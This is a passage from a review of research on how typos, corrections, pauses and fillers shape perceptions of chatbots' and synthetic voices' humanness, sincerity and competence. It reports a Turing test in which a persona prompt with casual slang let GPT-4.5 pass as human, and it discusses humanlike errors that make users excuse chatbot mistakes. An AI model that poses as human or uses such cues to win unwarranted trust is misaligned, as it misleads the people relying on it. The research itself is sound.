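The effect was much smaller when people took part in the chat (d = 0.33 to 0.47) than when they only looked at an agent's greeting without knowing what had written it (d = 1.07 to 1.45). A greeting of a few lines gives readers little else to judge by, whereas people who have exchanged several messages with Angela have also seen how well it responds. The comparison is rough because the experiments differ in other ways too, including the typos they used. But the smaller figures are probably a better guide to what a corrected typo would do in a real customer service chat.

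A corrected typo can be a strong cue of humanness, even in a screenshot. In Supplemental Study 1, Bluvstein and colleagues also varied whether the agent had a photograph of a person or a drawn avatar, and whether it gave a name. The corrected typo raised perceived humanness by 1.64 points, compared with 0.18 for the photograph and 0.14 for the name.

### What the humanness scale measures

Bluvstein and colleagues usually calculated humanness by averaging the answers to four questions:

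- To what extent did the agent seem human?
- How likely is it that the agent is a bot rather than a human?
- If you told a joke, would the agent get it?
- Does the agent ever get tired when working?

The second question is about identity, the joke question is about mind attribution, and the tiredness question is partly about having a body. The first could be about identity or human-likeness, depending on whether the reader already knows what the agent is. Answers to the four questions were positively correlated, which is the usual justification for averaging them. But they would be correlated even if the typo affected only the identity judgement, because anyone who decides that Angela is a person will naturally assume that she gets tired.

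The researchers report that their results also hold for the first question alone, so the questions about jokes and tiredness did not produce the whole effect. However, this result doesn't separate identity from human-likeness.

In Study 3's known-chatbot condition, all 127 participants correctly reported that the agent was a chatbot, and the researchers dropped the question about bots. The rise in the average rating from 2.53 to 3.25 therefore can't mean that anyone mistook the agent for a person. It suggests that a corrected typo can make a known chatbot seem somewhat more humanlike, or more as though it has a mind. The average was still below the middle of the scale, and the corrected typo didn't make the agent seem warmer.

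Only Supplemental Study 2 asked participants to decide whether Angela was a person or a chatbot. The 391 participants, all recruited at a university, answered "person" 20.3% of the time after corrected typos, 10.0% after uncorrected ones and 4.7% after none. Participants who saw corrected typos thus answered "person" about twice as often as those who saw uncorrected ones, but about four in five of them still answered "chatbot".

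The appendix describes the gap between 20.3% and 10.0% as not statistically significant, which may be a mistake. The percentages correspond to about 26 and 13 people in groups of roughly 130, and a standard test on those numbers gives a p-value of about 0.02, below the usual threshold of 0.05. Either way, this is one study with few "person" verdicts, and repeating the count in a larger study would be useful.

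Bührke and colleagues may have reached a different result partly because their humanness score included competence and conscientiousness, which typos tend to damage. Bluvstein and colleagues asked instead about jokes and tiredness, which have little to do with careful spelling. The two teams might have reached different conclusions about whether typos seem human even if they had shown people identical messages.

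### Helpful, but careless

Bluvstein and colleagues found that corrected typos made chatbots seem more human, but not always more helpful. In the three experiments where people only looked at messages, corrected typos clearly raised expectations that the agent would be helpful. In Study 1C, for example, expected helpfulness rose from 4.02 to 5.12. But people who chatted with Angela in Study 1A rated it about equally helpful with and without typos (4.91 and 4.70). The researchers suggest this was because Angela was asking personal questions and had no problem to solve.

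Corrected typos had no consistent effect on ratings of competence. They made no reliable difference in Studies 1A, 1B and 3, raised ratings slightly in Supplemental Study 1 and lowered them in Supplemental Study 2. In Study 3, people judged the agent more careless and error-prone after the typo (3.84 compared with 2.21). Readers can evidently notice carelessness without concluding that an agent is incompetent, perhaps because everyone makes typos.

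The researchers also tested whether people would tell a more humanlike agent more about themselves. In Study 1B, participants who saw corrected typos said they would share 6.6 of 18 kinds of private information, compared with 4.4 for the others. Study 2 found no such difference. Actual disclosure varied less. Angela asked ten personal questions in Study 2, and people answered an average of 7.4 when it made no typos, 7.8 when it corrected them and 7.9 when it left them uncorrected. Those differences could be due to chance.

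Bluvstein and colleagues suspect that two reactions cancel out. In Study 3, people who found the agent more human were more willing to share information with it, and people who found it careless were less willing. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not vary humanness and carelessness separately, so they could not show that either one affected people's willingness to share.

### Why a correction might seem human

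Bluvstein and colleagues offer two reasons why correcting a typo makes a writer seem more human. Someone who corrects a mistake must have been paying attention to what they wrote, and someone who bothers to fix a harmless typo apparently cares what the reader thinks of them. Most people doubt that machines do either. This explanation predicts that a typo helps only when the writer corrects it, and in Study 2 uncorrected typos added nothing.

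They also raise a rival explanation, that a typo suggests the writer has a body. Their typos mostly involved neighbouring keys, such as "o" for "p" in "helo", and only something with fingers hits the wrong key. They propose testing this by comparing a more obvious slip, such as "[" for "p", with a mistake unrelated to the keyboard layout, such as "h" for "p".

Their own results count against the simplest version of this idea, that a slip of the finger is enough to make Angela seem more human. The uncorrected typos in Study 2 did not have that effect. In Supplemental Study 2, Angela wrote "meat" for "meet" and "plajiarisim" for "plagiarism", which look like the errors of a poor speller rather than slips of the finger. Correcting them still made Angela seem more human, by about as much as in the other chats.

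Typos may still affect readers partly because they suggest that the writer has a body. When a writer follows "helo" with "*help", the correction shows that they knew the right word and only mistyped it.

A third possibility is that people have learned from experience, without any theory about minds or bodies, that correcting oneself with an asterisk is a human habit. People who use messaging apps have often seen friends do it and have rarely, if ever, seen software do it. Telephone callers learned in much the same way that machines did not say "um".

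This account also helps explain why uncorrected typos have so little effect. Readers can blame an uncorrected typo on whoever wrote the chatbot's script, as Bührke and colleagues' participants did. A correction is harder to explain that way, because a developer who noticed a typo in the script would fix it before any customer saw it, unless they had put both the typo and the correction there on purpose.

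### Watching a chatbot edit itself

In *Beyond Words*, Zhou and Hu (2024) built a chatbot that showed the editing people usually do before they press "send". Its replies appeared letter by letter, and it could pause, move its cursor back, delete a word and type another.

The researchers tested three versions of a chatbot, all of which wrote their replies with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. The first typed quickly and without interruption, the second hesitated, and the third both hesitated and edited its own text. Participants discussed their hobbies with each version without knowing whether they were talking to a person. The researchers had them wait 5 to 15 seconds to be connected, to make it seem more likely that they were talking to a person.

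On a five-point scale, the version that hesitated and edited averaged 2.9 for human-likeness, the fast one 2.5 and the one that only hesitated 1.7, but the differences in ratings were not statistically significant. Only 11 people provided usable data, of whom six preferred the editing version, three the fast one and two the one that only hesitated.

The poor score for hesitation alone is surprising, because Zhou and Hu cite earlier experiments in which chatbots that delayed their replies seemed more human than ones that answered almost instantly. The content of the replies may explain the score. GPT-3.5 generated each conversation anew, and participants complained that the hesitant version ignored the context and repeated itself. A pause might suggest thought only when a good answer follows, and otherwise just waste the reader's time.

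The participants' comments may be more useful than the ratings. Several liked the self-editing and called that version genuine or smart. One noticed it correcting its typos and found this apparent imitation of a human "creepy". Another thought the visible corrections were a language model's unfinished output and advised the developers to hide them.

Some of the edits were odd. The program sometimes created "mistakes" by replacing a word with a synonym or inserting an unnecessary one, then restoring the original text. People do revise their wording, but this program selected its changes at random, as did Wang and colleagues' rule-based program for speech.

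### Casual typing in a Turing test

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) made machines compete directly with people, which none of the experiments above did. Each judge exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at once, in two windows side by side, for up to five minutes, and then had to say which was the human. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The researchers recruited 126 students and 158 online workers and analysed 1,023 games.

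GPT-4.5 reached 73% only when its prompt gave it the persona of a rather introverted 19-year-old interested in internet culture and video games. The prompt included instructions to write very short replies, use some slang, leave out apostrophes and never end a sentence with a full stop. Without the persona, it won 36% of its games. For Meta's Llama 3.1, the persona raised the figure from 38% to 56%.

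The prompt did not ask for typos or corrections. A reader would probably see "dont" without its apostrophe as a casual typing habit and not expect a correction. The persona also made the model reserved, dry and ignorant of many things. The experiment therefore shows that an informal character can help a machine pass for human, but not how much the imperfect writing contributed.

Jones and Bergen used a language model to sort the reasons judges gave for their choices, and 27% concerned linguistic style, which covers slang, length and formatting as well as spelling. One judge explained a choice by saying "they had a typo". Another chose a chat partner because an error "made Witness B feel more human". The researchers give the second remark as an example of reasoning from a lack of knowledge, and judges who reasoned this way tended to be right more often than most. Missing knowledge may be a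 better clue than bad spelling, since a language model that can answer almost anything has to withhold answers to seem ignorant.

Jones and Bergen deny that the models won by superficial tricks alone. They argue that to win a game, a machine has to seem more human than the real person in the other window, not merely plausible. Their point is reasonable but not conclusive, because the real person may not have typed the way judges expect people to type. A machine that imitates the stereotype of a casual young texter could therefore beat a person who writes carefully.

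The researchers also had to slow the machines down, delaying each message by one second, plus about 0.3 seconds per character, a little time to read the previous message, and a random amount to imitate thinking. A 30-character reply therefore took at least about ten seconds. These delays were not enough to make a machine convincing. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, had the same kind of delay and won only 23% of its games.

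Readers' expectations have probably changed since some of these experiments. Bluvstein and colleagues presented Study 1A as research on wellbeing during COVID-19, when few people had talked to a chatbot as fluent as today's. They included the question about jokes because people generally believed AI systems could not feel emotions. Someone who has since asked a chatbot to explain a joke might answer differently.

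Modern chatbots spell almost perfectly, so a typo may now distinguish people from machines better than it did when chatbots were clumsy. But anyone can tell a language model to make typos and correct them, and readers who know this have reason to ignore both. The judge who trusted a typo in Jones and Bergen's test did so in 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT was released.

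## What hesitation suggests about a speaker's mind and honesty

When a speaker says "um", listeners guess at the cause, much as readers do when they take a typo for a sign of a human writer. The speaker may be thinking, unsure, nervous or making something up. What listeners conclude about the speaker depends on which cause seems most likely, so the same sound can make someone seem thoughtful in one conversation and dishonest in another.

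### Looking for a cause

In the classic experiments reported in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, Brennan and Williams (1995) recorded people answering general-knowledge questions and played the recordings to listeners, who rated how likely each speaker was to know the answer. A long wait before an answer lowered the rating. A long wait before "I don't know" raised it, presumably because the speaker seemed to be trying to recall something half remembered, while a quick "I don't know" suggested that the speaker had nothing to recall.

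Brennan and Williams then edited the recordings so that responses came after either one second or five, and the pattern held, so the wait itself affected the ratings. An "uh" or "um" in the pause strengthened both effects. The researchers found no sign that listeners drew different conclusions from the two sounds, although Clark and Fox Tree later argued that speakers use them to signal delays of different lengths.

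Listeners apparently took a pause as evidence that the speaker was searching for an answer, then considered what the search implied, given how it ended. If pauses simply made a bad impression, a slow "I don't know" would have counted against the speaker too. Listeners draw other conclusions from disfluencies in the same way. *The Role of Fillers* (2010) lists a speaker's certainty, difficulty in producing the sentence, honesty and comfort with the topic among them. Orena and White (2015) raise the possibility that even young children infer why a speaker is hesitating and use this to predict what the speaker will name.

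Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how such an inference would work for lying:

odds of lying after the pause = odds of lying before it × (chance that a liar pauses ÷ chance that a truthful person pauses)

Suppose a listener believes that liars wait five seconds before answering 30% of the time and truthful people 10% of the time, so the wait is three times as likely from a liar. If a friend praises a cake and the listener initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the praise is false, a five-second wait raises that to 25%. If the listener starts at 50%, as one might with a suspect in a police interview, the same wait raises it to 75%. But if the question is so hard that truthful people also wait 30% of the time, the wait is equally likely from either and doesn't change the listener's suspicion.

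These numbers are only illustrative, and people don't do this calculation in conversation. But the formula implies that a pause should matter less when the listener can see an innocent reason for it, and researchers have tested this prediction several times.

### An apology for nerves

In one of the clearest tests, *Pardon my disfluency*, Kirkland, Gustafson and Székely (2023) trained a speech synthesiser on nine hours of one man's largely unscripted talk from a podcast about computer hardware. The synthesiser then gave short lectures on scientific subjects, such as how to measure the expansion of the universe. In some versions the voice repeated words, sometimes in ways that people often do ("the the echoes") and sometimes in less usual ways ("in in this lecture").

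Thirty-two people each rated five clips on seven-point scales. For half of the people, every clip also included a short apology for being anxious, spoken in the same voice. The table shows the average ratings of the speaker's general competence.

| Version of the lecture | Without the apology | With the apology |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 5.69 | 5.13 |
| Four repetitions | 4.69 | 5.19 |
| Eight repetitions, four of them less usual | 3.38 | 4.81 |
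| Eight repetitions, all of common kinds | 4.13 | 4.63 |

Without the apology, the worst version lowered the speaker's rating by 2.31 points. With the apology, it lowered the rating by 0.32 points, and none of the differences in the right-hand column was statistically significant. The apology also removed most of the drop in a second rating, which measured how much listeners would rely on the speaker to teach them something new.

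An apology removed most of the penalty for repetitions, even though it doesn't make "in in this lecture" any easier to follow. The listeners seem to have accepted nerves as the cause and stopped blaming the speaker's ability. A simpler explanation for the penalty would be that repetitions make speech harder to follow, and that people think less of whatever is hard to follow. In partial support of this, Bibyk, Fazio and Watson, in *The impact of speech disfluencies on the believability and recall of sentences*, call it well established that people are more likely to believe sentences that they process easily. It could also explain why the less usual repetitions did more harm, but it doesn't explain why the apology helped so much.

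However, each group had only 16 listeners, and those who heard the apology also had to rate how anxious the speaker sounded. That question may have drawn their attention to nerves as much as the apology did. The apology also didn't help the fluent lecture, which scored lower with it than without it, though in groups this small that difference could easily be chance.

### Hearing a mind in a voice

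A listener who attributes an "um" to thought, doubt, nervousness or an intent to deceive has, at least for the moment, assumed that the speaker has a mind. But adding an "um" to a machine's speech won't necessarily make people believe that the machine has a mind, since they can also attribute the "um" to slow software or a programmer's choice.

The best-known evidence on voice and mind attribution comes from *Mistaking Minds and Machines* (Schroeder and Epley, 2016). Participants read or heard the same words and judged whether a human or a computer had composed them. Those who heard the words were more likely to say a human, even when a computer had generated the script. Watching a person perform the script in a subtitled video did not have this effect, so the effect came from the voice. In the last of the four experiments, it disappeared when the speech lacked natural variation in pace and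 intonation.

Schroeder and Epley did not isolate whether pauses make a voice sound as if someone is thinking. Pauses are part of how pace varies, but pace and intonation changed together in their study, and either could have produced the whole effect. Their participants also judged the writer's identity, which the researchers treat as a sign of mind attribution. The two are surely related, but a person could be sure that a computer wrote something and still wonder what it was thinking.

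Listeners in Kirkland and colleagues' study came closer to crediting a machine with feelings. Those who heard the apology rated the voice's anxiety at 4.69 out of 7, significantly above the midpoint of 4. The researchers conclude that people seem to attribute states such as anxiety to speakers they know are not real. But the voice had just told these listeners that it was anxious, so they may only have been repeating what they had heard. The researchers did not ask the group who heard no apology to rate the voice's anxiety, so there is no rating to compare.

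A corrected typo suggests that the writer was monitoring the message, but errors in writing can also seem to reveal feeling. Blunden and Brodsky's *Beyond the Emoticon* (2021) reports six studies of email in which typos made the sender's emotion seem stronger, whether it was negative or positive. Readers also partly excused mistakes in emotional messages because they blamed them on the sender's state of mind as well as a lack of intelligence.

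Their findings concern human senders. Readers can easily attribute a typo in an angry email to the sender's anger because they assume a person typed it. Some users of Bührke and colleagues' e-bike chatbot, by contrast, blamed its typing errors on the developer.

### Slow answers and perceived lies

The largest body of evidence suggests that hesitation makes speakers seem less sincere. *Slow lies* (Ziano and Wang, 2021) reports fourteen experiments with 7,565 participants in the United States, Britain and France. The experiments studied silent response delays, without any "um".

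In one experiment, participants heard a speaker answer "Yes, I did" when asked whether they had liked a friend's cake, or "No, I didn't" when asked whether they had stolen money from a former employer. The researchers used a single recording of each answer and varied only the length of the silence before it. The 1,133 participants who passed an attention check rated the speaker's sincerity from 1 to 7.

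| Delay before the answer | Fall in perceived sincerity compared with an immediate answer |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| 2 seconds | 0.41 |
| 3 seconds | 0.49 |
| 5 seconds | 0.83 |
| 10 seconds | 0.85 |

A two-second delay was enough to make speakers seem clearly less honest, and the effect levelled off after five seconds. In a further experiment, participants watched videos of a police interview in which an actor denied stealing money. They judged the suspect guilty 40% of the time when he denied it immediately and 73% of the time when he waited about five seconds.

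Ziano and Wang also tested why this happens. They suspected that people think a speaker who delays is holding back the true answer or inventing a false one. So they described a woman called Michelle answering a friend's question, without mentioning any delay, and told some participants what was going on in her mind. Both explanations lowered her sincerity rating even without a delay. She was rated 3.31 when she seemed to be suppressing another thought, compared with 4.97 otherwise, and 4.26 when she seemed to be improvising, compared with 5.65 otherwise.

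The prediction about innocent causes also held up. Participants read about John, who denied an offence either immediately or after ten seconds. When he was accused of stealing candy earlier that day, the delay lowered his perceived sincerity by 1.62 points. When the alleged theft was ten years old, which anyone might need a moment to remember, the delay lowered it by only 0.46 points, a drop that could be due to chance. But a man accused of a murder ten years ago shouldn't have to search his memory, and in that case the delay still lowered his perceived sincerity by 0.83 points.

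Telling people to disregard the delay helped only in part. Without such an instruction, participants judged suspects guilty 31% of the time after a prompt denial and 75% after a slow one. With it, the figures were 35% and 60%. (The text of the paper gives 41% in place of 35%, but the counts for the two actors, 49 of 143 and 51 of 143, come to 35%.)

It is less clear how much such judgements affect behaviour. French students found suspects who were slow to answer less sincere and judged them guilty 70% of the time, compared with 49% for quick ones. But when asked how much of an imaginary euro they would donate to each, they gave the slow suspects 24 cents and the quick ones 25.

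Ziano and Wang deliberately used only simple questions with short answers, because people expect complicated questions to take longer to answer. We can therefore learn little from their results about pauses before explanations or advice. The results also don't show whether an "um" would have made the wait seem more or less honest, which a different group of researchers has studied.

### An "um" in a game of deception

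*Cues to Lying May be Deceptive* (Loy, Rohde and Corley, 2018) built on an experiment that the same researchers published in 2017. In the earlier experiment, participants heard a recorded speaker, who might be lying, name one of two pictured objects as the hiding place of some treasure. They clicked on the object where they thought it was. Their eyes and mouse moved towards the named object after a fluent sentence and towards the other object after a disfluent one. This happened very soon after they heard the name, whether the hesitation came at the start or in the middle of the sentence. *Veritable Untruths* (Li, Rohde and Corley, 2021) likewise found that people were less likely to click on the hat after hearing that the treasure was "behind thee, uh, hat".

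A reaction that fast might be a habit of associating "um" with lies, with no reasoning about causes. King, Loy and Corley (2018), in *Contextual Effects on Online Pragmatic Inferences of Deception*, tested this and found that listeners can take a brief outside cause of the disfluency into account, which a habit would not allow. Yet in other eye-tracking experiments, listeners made no allowance for speakers who were using a second language, although this is a good reason to hesitate. Perhaps listeners notice a momentary cause more readily than one that affects everything the speaker says. The kind of cue also matters. *Interpreting nonverbal cues to deception in real time* reports that speakers' body movements had only a marginal effect on which object people chose.

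For the 2018 study, Loy and colleagues replaced the recordings with live opponents. Twenty-four pairs of British students and other volunteers each played 48 rounds of the treasure game. The speaker could see where the treasure was and tried to mislead the guesser, by lying or by telling a truth the guesser would not believe. Whoever scored more points won an extra pound. Speakers told the truth 54% of the time, and guessers believed them 56% of the time.

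Guessers distrusted pauses, whether silent or filled, but speakers paused slightly more often when they were telling the truth. Loy and colleagues found that a pause multiplied the odds that a statement was true by 1.30 and the odds that the guesser believed it by 0.67. If a statement without a pause had an even chance of being true and of being believed, a pause would raise the first chance to about 57% and lower the second to about 40%. In terms of Bayes' rule, guessers acted as though the likelihood ratio for lying were above 1, when in this game it was below 1. They were right 48% of the time, no better than chance.

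The researchers suggest that liars know what listeners expect and take care to speak smoothly. In earlier work they review, a convicted murderer said "um" less often in false statements than in true ones, and people in an experiment hesitated more when telling complicated lies and less when telling simple ones. Reviews that pool many such experiments reach different conclusions about whether liars say "um" more often.

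The result for guessers is firmer than the one for speakers. Loy and colleagues compared 32 statistical models with different combinations of cues. All the models that came close to the best one at predicting guessers' choices included pauses. Among the models that best predicted whether speakers were lying, two left pauses out, and the best model was only slightly ahead of the others. It is therefore reasonable to believe that people hear pauses as a sign of lying in a setting like this, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that honest people generally pause more.

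### Evidence that hesitation sounds sincere

An unrehearsed remark seems less calculated than a polished one, and Kirkland and colleagues predicted that more disfluent speech would sound friendlier and more sincere. To test this in the first of their two experiments, they had 20 listeners each rate 14 clips of 30 to 40 seconds. In the clips, a synthetic voice gave either a lecture or instructions in outdoor skills, such as building a shelter. It repeated four or eight words, with or without an "um" in the middle of each repetition.

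The "um" made the speaker seem less confident and less worth learning from, but it had no overall effect on how sincere the speaker seemed. Repetitions affected perceived sincerity only in clips that also contained "um". Perceived friendliness did not change.

The paper is inconsistent about the direction of this last effect. According to the abstract and the discussion, more disfluent speech seemed less sincere. But according to the results section, listeners rated the eight-repetition version with common repetitions as more sincere than both of the others. This also contradicts the sentence just before it, which states that the number of repetitions mattered and their type did not, because the two eight-repetition versions differed only in type. The results section most likely names the wrong version, since all the other statements would be consistent if the four-repetition version was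 the one rated more sincere.

On that reading, a voice that said "um" and repeated eight words seemed less sincere than one that said "um" and repeated four. All the clips in the experiment were disfluent, so even this result doesn't show that hesitant speech sounds less sincere than fluent speech. The second experiment included fluent clips but no question about sincerity.

An older student thesis, *Enhancing Synthetic Speech with Filled Pauses* (Kock, 2007), is more encouraging. Kock measured where filled pauses fell and how long they lasted in an episode of a Dutch television talk show, then used these measurements to place them in synthetic speech. Part of the experiment concerned mitigation, the idea that an "um" softens a refusal or an objection. Kock reports that filled pauses can influence how friendly and honest the speaker seems. The summary does not give the direction or size of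 this influence, but the thesis set out to show that filled pauses can play a positive role, which suggests that the influence was favourable.

Research on human speakers offers only scattered support for the idea that hesitation makes a speaker seem more sincere. Ziano and Wang's review mentions a 1982 experiment in which slower answers seemed more sincere, and others in which answers of middling speed seemed most sincere. They attribute the disagreement to small samples (the 1982 experiment had 96 participants) and to designs in which researchers measured response times but did not control them. In the larger experiments, where only the delay changed, slower answers consistently seemed less sincere.

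### Self-repair in a machine's speech

None of these experiments with synthetic voices tested a self-repair like the one in the pharmacy call, "until five, sorry, until four". Kirkland and colleagues tested repetitions and filled pauses, and Kock and Jacka and colleagues tested only filled pauses. A self-repair delays the sentence as a repetition does, but it also reveals a mistake.

In the treasure game, human speakers broke off and restarted 109 times, replaced a word 36 times and added a missing one 12 times, as in "behind the open- more open book". Loy and colleagues grouped these as repairs. Pauses predicted whether guessers believed a statement better than repairs did. Repairs came second among the five speech cues, but the best model did not include them. Restarts and replacements went with slightly less belief and additions with slightly more, but with only 12 additions in 1,149 statements,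 that difference may well be noise.

A spoken correction might make a machine seem attentive, as a corrected typo can, though the analogy is imperfect because a wrong closing time, unlike a typo such as "helo", misinforms the listener. A fair test would have the same synthetic voice give the correct time fluently, after an "um", or as a correction to a wrong time. Researchers could then ask listeners separately whether the speaker seemed sincere and whether it seemed to know the hours.

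### A confession, a factual answer and a sales call

Designers who add hesitations to a voice sometimes hope it will sound more sincere. If listeners judge hesitation by its likely cause, whether this works should depend heavily on what the voice is saying.

If a driver rings a neighbour and says, after a long pause, "Um, it was me who hit your car," the neighbour has little reason to suspect an invented story, because people seldom lie to their own disadvantage. Shame or reluctance explains the pause better. Ziano and Wang found a similar pattern when they asked people to imagine a best friend tasting their cake. Waiting 15 seconds before saying "It's really good" lowered the friend's perceived sincerity by 1.17 points, while the same wait before "It's really bad" lowered it by only 0.43. In other scenarios they tested, including one where a suspect admits guilt, the effect also depended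 on whether the answer was unwelcome.

A confession is therefore the most favourable of the three cases, but the pause still did not help. The friend who seemed most sincere was the one who said immediately that the cake was really bad. A stumble might make the driver's remorse seem stronger, as typos did for the emotions in Blunden and Brodsky's emails, but people can believe that someone is upset without believing that they are sorry.

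Listeners rarely doubt a speaker's sincerity when the answer is factual. A woman who calls a pharmacy's AI system to ask about Sunday hours has no reason to suspect a lie, so the most likely explanation for an "um" is that the speaker isn't sure. Brennan and Williams' results suggest that she will rate the AI's knowledge lower, though she may also find it more honest for showing doubt.

If she asked a harder question, such as whether two medicines were safe to take together, she would expect the speaker to think or look it up, and an instant answer might worry her more than a slow one. If she knew the speaker was a machine, though, she could attribute the delay to slow software. Ziano and Wang cite research in which slow responses undermined trust in algorithms' predictions but not in people's.

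A sales call is the hardest case for the claim, because the customer knows that the seller has a reason to mislead. Suppose the customer asks whether the price will go up after the first year, and the voice says, "Um ... no." This closely resembles the treasure game, in which both players knew that the speaker gained by deceiving the guesser. In that game, a pause made people less likely to believe the speaker. The customer's question is also easy for a seller to answer, so difficulty would hardly explain the hesitation.

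Pauses at other points in the call may help by giving the customer a chance to respond. *The Power of Pausing*, a study of everyday conversations such as those between customers and service staff, reports that speakers who paused drew words of agreement from their partners, and that this led the partners to judge them more positively. A customer can say "right" or "yeah" when the seller pauses after explaining something, but a pause before the seller answers a question about the price gives the customer time to wonder what the seller is working out.

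## Competence, preference and reliance on advice

A customer who believes that a sales voice is sincere may still doubt that the price it gives is correct. People can also rate a voice as competent without wanting to talk to it or following its advice, though competence, preference and reliance are all often called trust. As *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) explains, reliance is appropriate only when the advice is accurate enough for the task, so a design that increases reliance can do harm.

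Torre argues in *The impact of voice on trust attributions* that people's stated opinions of a speaker do not predict whether they will actually trust that speaker. Torre therefore used an investment game, which measures trust by how much money players hand over to a partner.

Different measures of trust can also give different results. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024), 2,165 Americans asked a simulated language model about subjects such as medications, travel and cooking. Some only read the answers, while others also heard a synthetic voice read them out. The voice raised ratings of how accurate the answers were, but made no reliable difference to ratings of the system's overall trustworthiness or to whether people said they would check the answers elsewhere. Whether the study shows that a voice increases trust therefore depends on which measure is used.

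### Competence in a naming game

Jacka and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on whether an "uh" affects how competent a machine seems, and its result is easy to overstate. Players and a speech agent took turns naming pictures on a grid for the other to find. Some squares were visible only to the player and others, supposedly, only to the agent. The agent was a set of recordings, and its hesitant version began its descriptions with "uh" or "um". Players filled in a questionnaire before and after the game that included nine items on competence and dependability.

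The analysis covers 56 people, of whom 30 played with the fluent agent and 26 with the hesitant one. The fluent agent's competence rating fell sharply (t = 5.68), while the hesitant agent's barely moved (t = 0.22). A test of whether the two changes differed gave F(1,54) = 13.77, far more than chance would usually produce. From that figure one can work out how much of the variation in players' changes of opinion went with the type of voice:

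partial η² = 13.77 ÷ (13.77 + 54) = 0.20

That is about a fifth, a substantial effect. (The paper prints 0.062 under the same name. This is probably generalised eta squared, a related measure that comes out smaller because it also counts the differences between players.)

Players filled in the first questionnaire before they had heard the agent, so their answers recorded what they expected of speech agents in general. The hesitant agent's competence rating did not go up, but it roughly met those expectations, while the fluent agent's fell short. Since the researchers assigned players to the two versions at random, it is fair to conclude that the "uhs" prevented a disappointment. The result doesn't show whether they would improve people's opinion of an agent that wasn't disappointing anyone.

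It is unclear why the fluent agent disappointed people. Jacka and colleagues had expected the hesitant agent to seem less competent, but they suggest that its hesitations suited an ambiguous game in which neither partner could see the whole grid. An agent that never hesitated may have seemed not to notice the difficulty. The same reasoning would also explain why Kirkland and colleagues' synthetic lecturer seemed less competent when it stumbled, since listeners expect a lecturer to have prepared.

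Another possibility is that players gave more weight to the agent's manner than they would in a task with visible results, because they never learned whether they had clicked on the right picture and so couldn't tell how useful its descriptions were. The fluent and disfluent versions did not differ reliably in how humanlike they seemed, which is evidence against the explanation that a voice trained on spontaneous speech sounds odd, and so less humanlike, when it is perfectly fluent.

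The researchers also recorded how players described pictures to the agent, which is a measure of behaviour but not of reliance. For example, a player might call the target "the small ring" because a larger ring sat on one of the player's private squares. The agent couldn't see the larger ring, so the word "small" gave it no useful information. Players seemed to add such words more often with the hesitant agent, but the estimate was too uncertain to establish a difference. Even a firm result would have been hard to interpret, since players might have added the words because they thought the agent could cope with them, or because they thought it was struggling and needed help.

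### Voices people would rather talk to

People can think a voice perfectly competent and still not want to talk to it. In Girard and colleagues' customer-service study, listeners compared synthetic voices with trained actors. They chose the synthetic voice as the more human-sounding in only 19% of trials, but as the one they would rather talk to in 36%. They preferred the best-liked system, from Cartesia, in 49% of trials, about as often as they preferred the actors.

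A voice that sounds less human than an actor therefore loses some of its appeal, but far from all of it. Girard and colleagues give the example of a bored or curt representative, who may sound more human than an enthusiastic one without appealing more to customers. The same could be true of a hesitant representative.

Their evidence on pacing gives designers little reason to add pauses. Speech that was faster or had fewer pauses between clauses tended to be preferred and to sound more human. Speech with more varied pitch also tended to be preferred, but it did not reliably sound more human.

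However, the researchers measured silences of at least a fifth of a second, not fillers, and the finding is only correlational. The analysis allowed for six other features of delivery, including speed and pitch variation, but a voice that pauses little at commas may also be warmer or clearer in ways the analysis did not capture.

Developers who want to tune pauses without a listening test sometimes use software that predicts how natural a voice will sound. Girard and colleagues tried three such programs. None reliably predicted which voice people would rather talk to, and all three scored the human actors below every synthetic system.

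### Mistakes that people excuse

Bluvstein and colleagues found that corrected typos made an agent seem more helpful to people who read its messages but not to people who chatted with it. Brendel and colleagues instead studied how a chatbot's minor errors affect users' satisfaction with the service. They reason that people look for the cause of an event when it seems abnormal, and that a small mistake seems more normal from something humanlike. Users of a humanlike chatbot should therefore be less likely to ask why the mistake happened or to hold it against the service. Two experiments generally supported this account.

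*Is It Me, or Is It You?* (Hildebrandt, Brendel and Dennis, 2024) reports an earlier pair of experiments with 252 participants, which suggest that perceived humanness also affects satisfaction through people's emotional response to the chatbot. The researchers recommend giving chatbots humanlike elements such as a name and an avatar.

Brendel and colleagues conclude that a humanlike design is most important for chatbots that are likely to make errors, such as those built on language models. This makes sense as advice on keeping customers happy, but it is more worrying if customers also rely on the chatbot for information. If users shrug off a wrong date instead of wondering about it, they won't find out whether the chatbot often gets dates wrong. The experiments measured satisfaction, so they don't show whether people who excuse an error go on to accept more bad advice.

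It is also uncertain whether saying "um" would make listeners equally lenient toward a voice. The proposed explanation depends on the system seeming more human, and the hesitations in Jacka and colleagues' game did not reliably have that effect.

### How long people wait for an answer

Response delay is the simplest kind of hesitation to study, but the findings conflict. *Investigating the Effects of Response Times in Human-AI Communication on User Perception* (Lavnikevich, 2026), a master's thesis from Aachen, reviews several of the experiments. Moon (1999) found a chatbot's messages most persuasive after a delay of 5 to 10 seconds. Holtgraves and colleagues (2007) found that a chatbot seemed more reliable when it replied after 1 second than after 10. Tan and colleagues (2026) found that a chatbot's answers seemed less thoughtful and less useful after 2 seconds than after 9 or 20, though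 at 20 seconds some people began to doubt the system.

Part of the disagreement may come from what people think is happening during the wait. Efendić and colleagues (2020) described predictions that had been produced quickly or slowly. People rated slow predictions as more accurate when they came from a human and less accurate when they came from an algorithm, apparently because they assumed that prediction is hard for people and easy for computers. This difference disappeared when the researchers varied the difficulty of the task directly.

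Lavnikevich tested whether a delay affects what people believe. Participants put 100 prepared questions to a simulated AI and had a few seconds to say whether they believed each answer. They knew that half the answers were wrong. Some questions were simple, such as which planet has the shortest day (the system answered Saturn, but it is Jupiter). Others asked for an explanation, such as why metal feels colder than wood. Each answer came after either 0.4 or 6 seconds. Thirty-six people used a text chat, and 34 others read the questions aloud and heard a synthetic voice reply. The table shows the share of answers they believed.

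| Type of question | Text, 0.4 seconds | Text, 6 seconds | Voice, 0.4 seconds | Voice, 6 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 62.5% | 60.1% | 67.0% | 65.4% |
| Complex | 66.9% | 69.4% | 71.7% | 68.7% |

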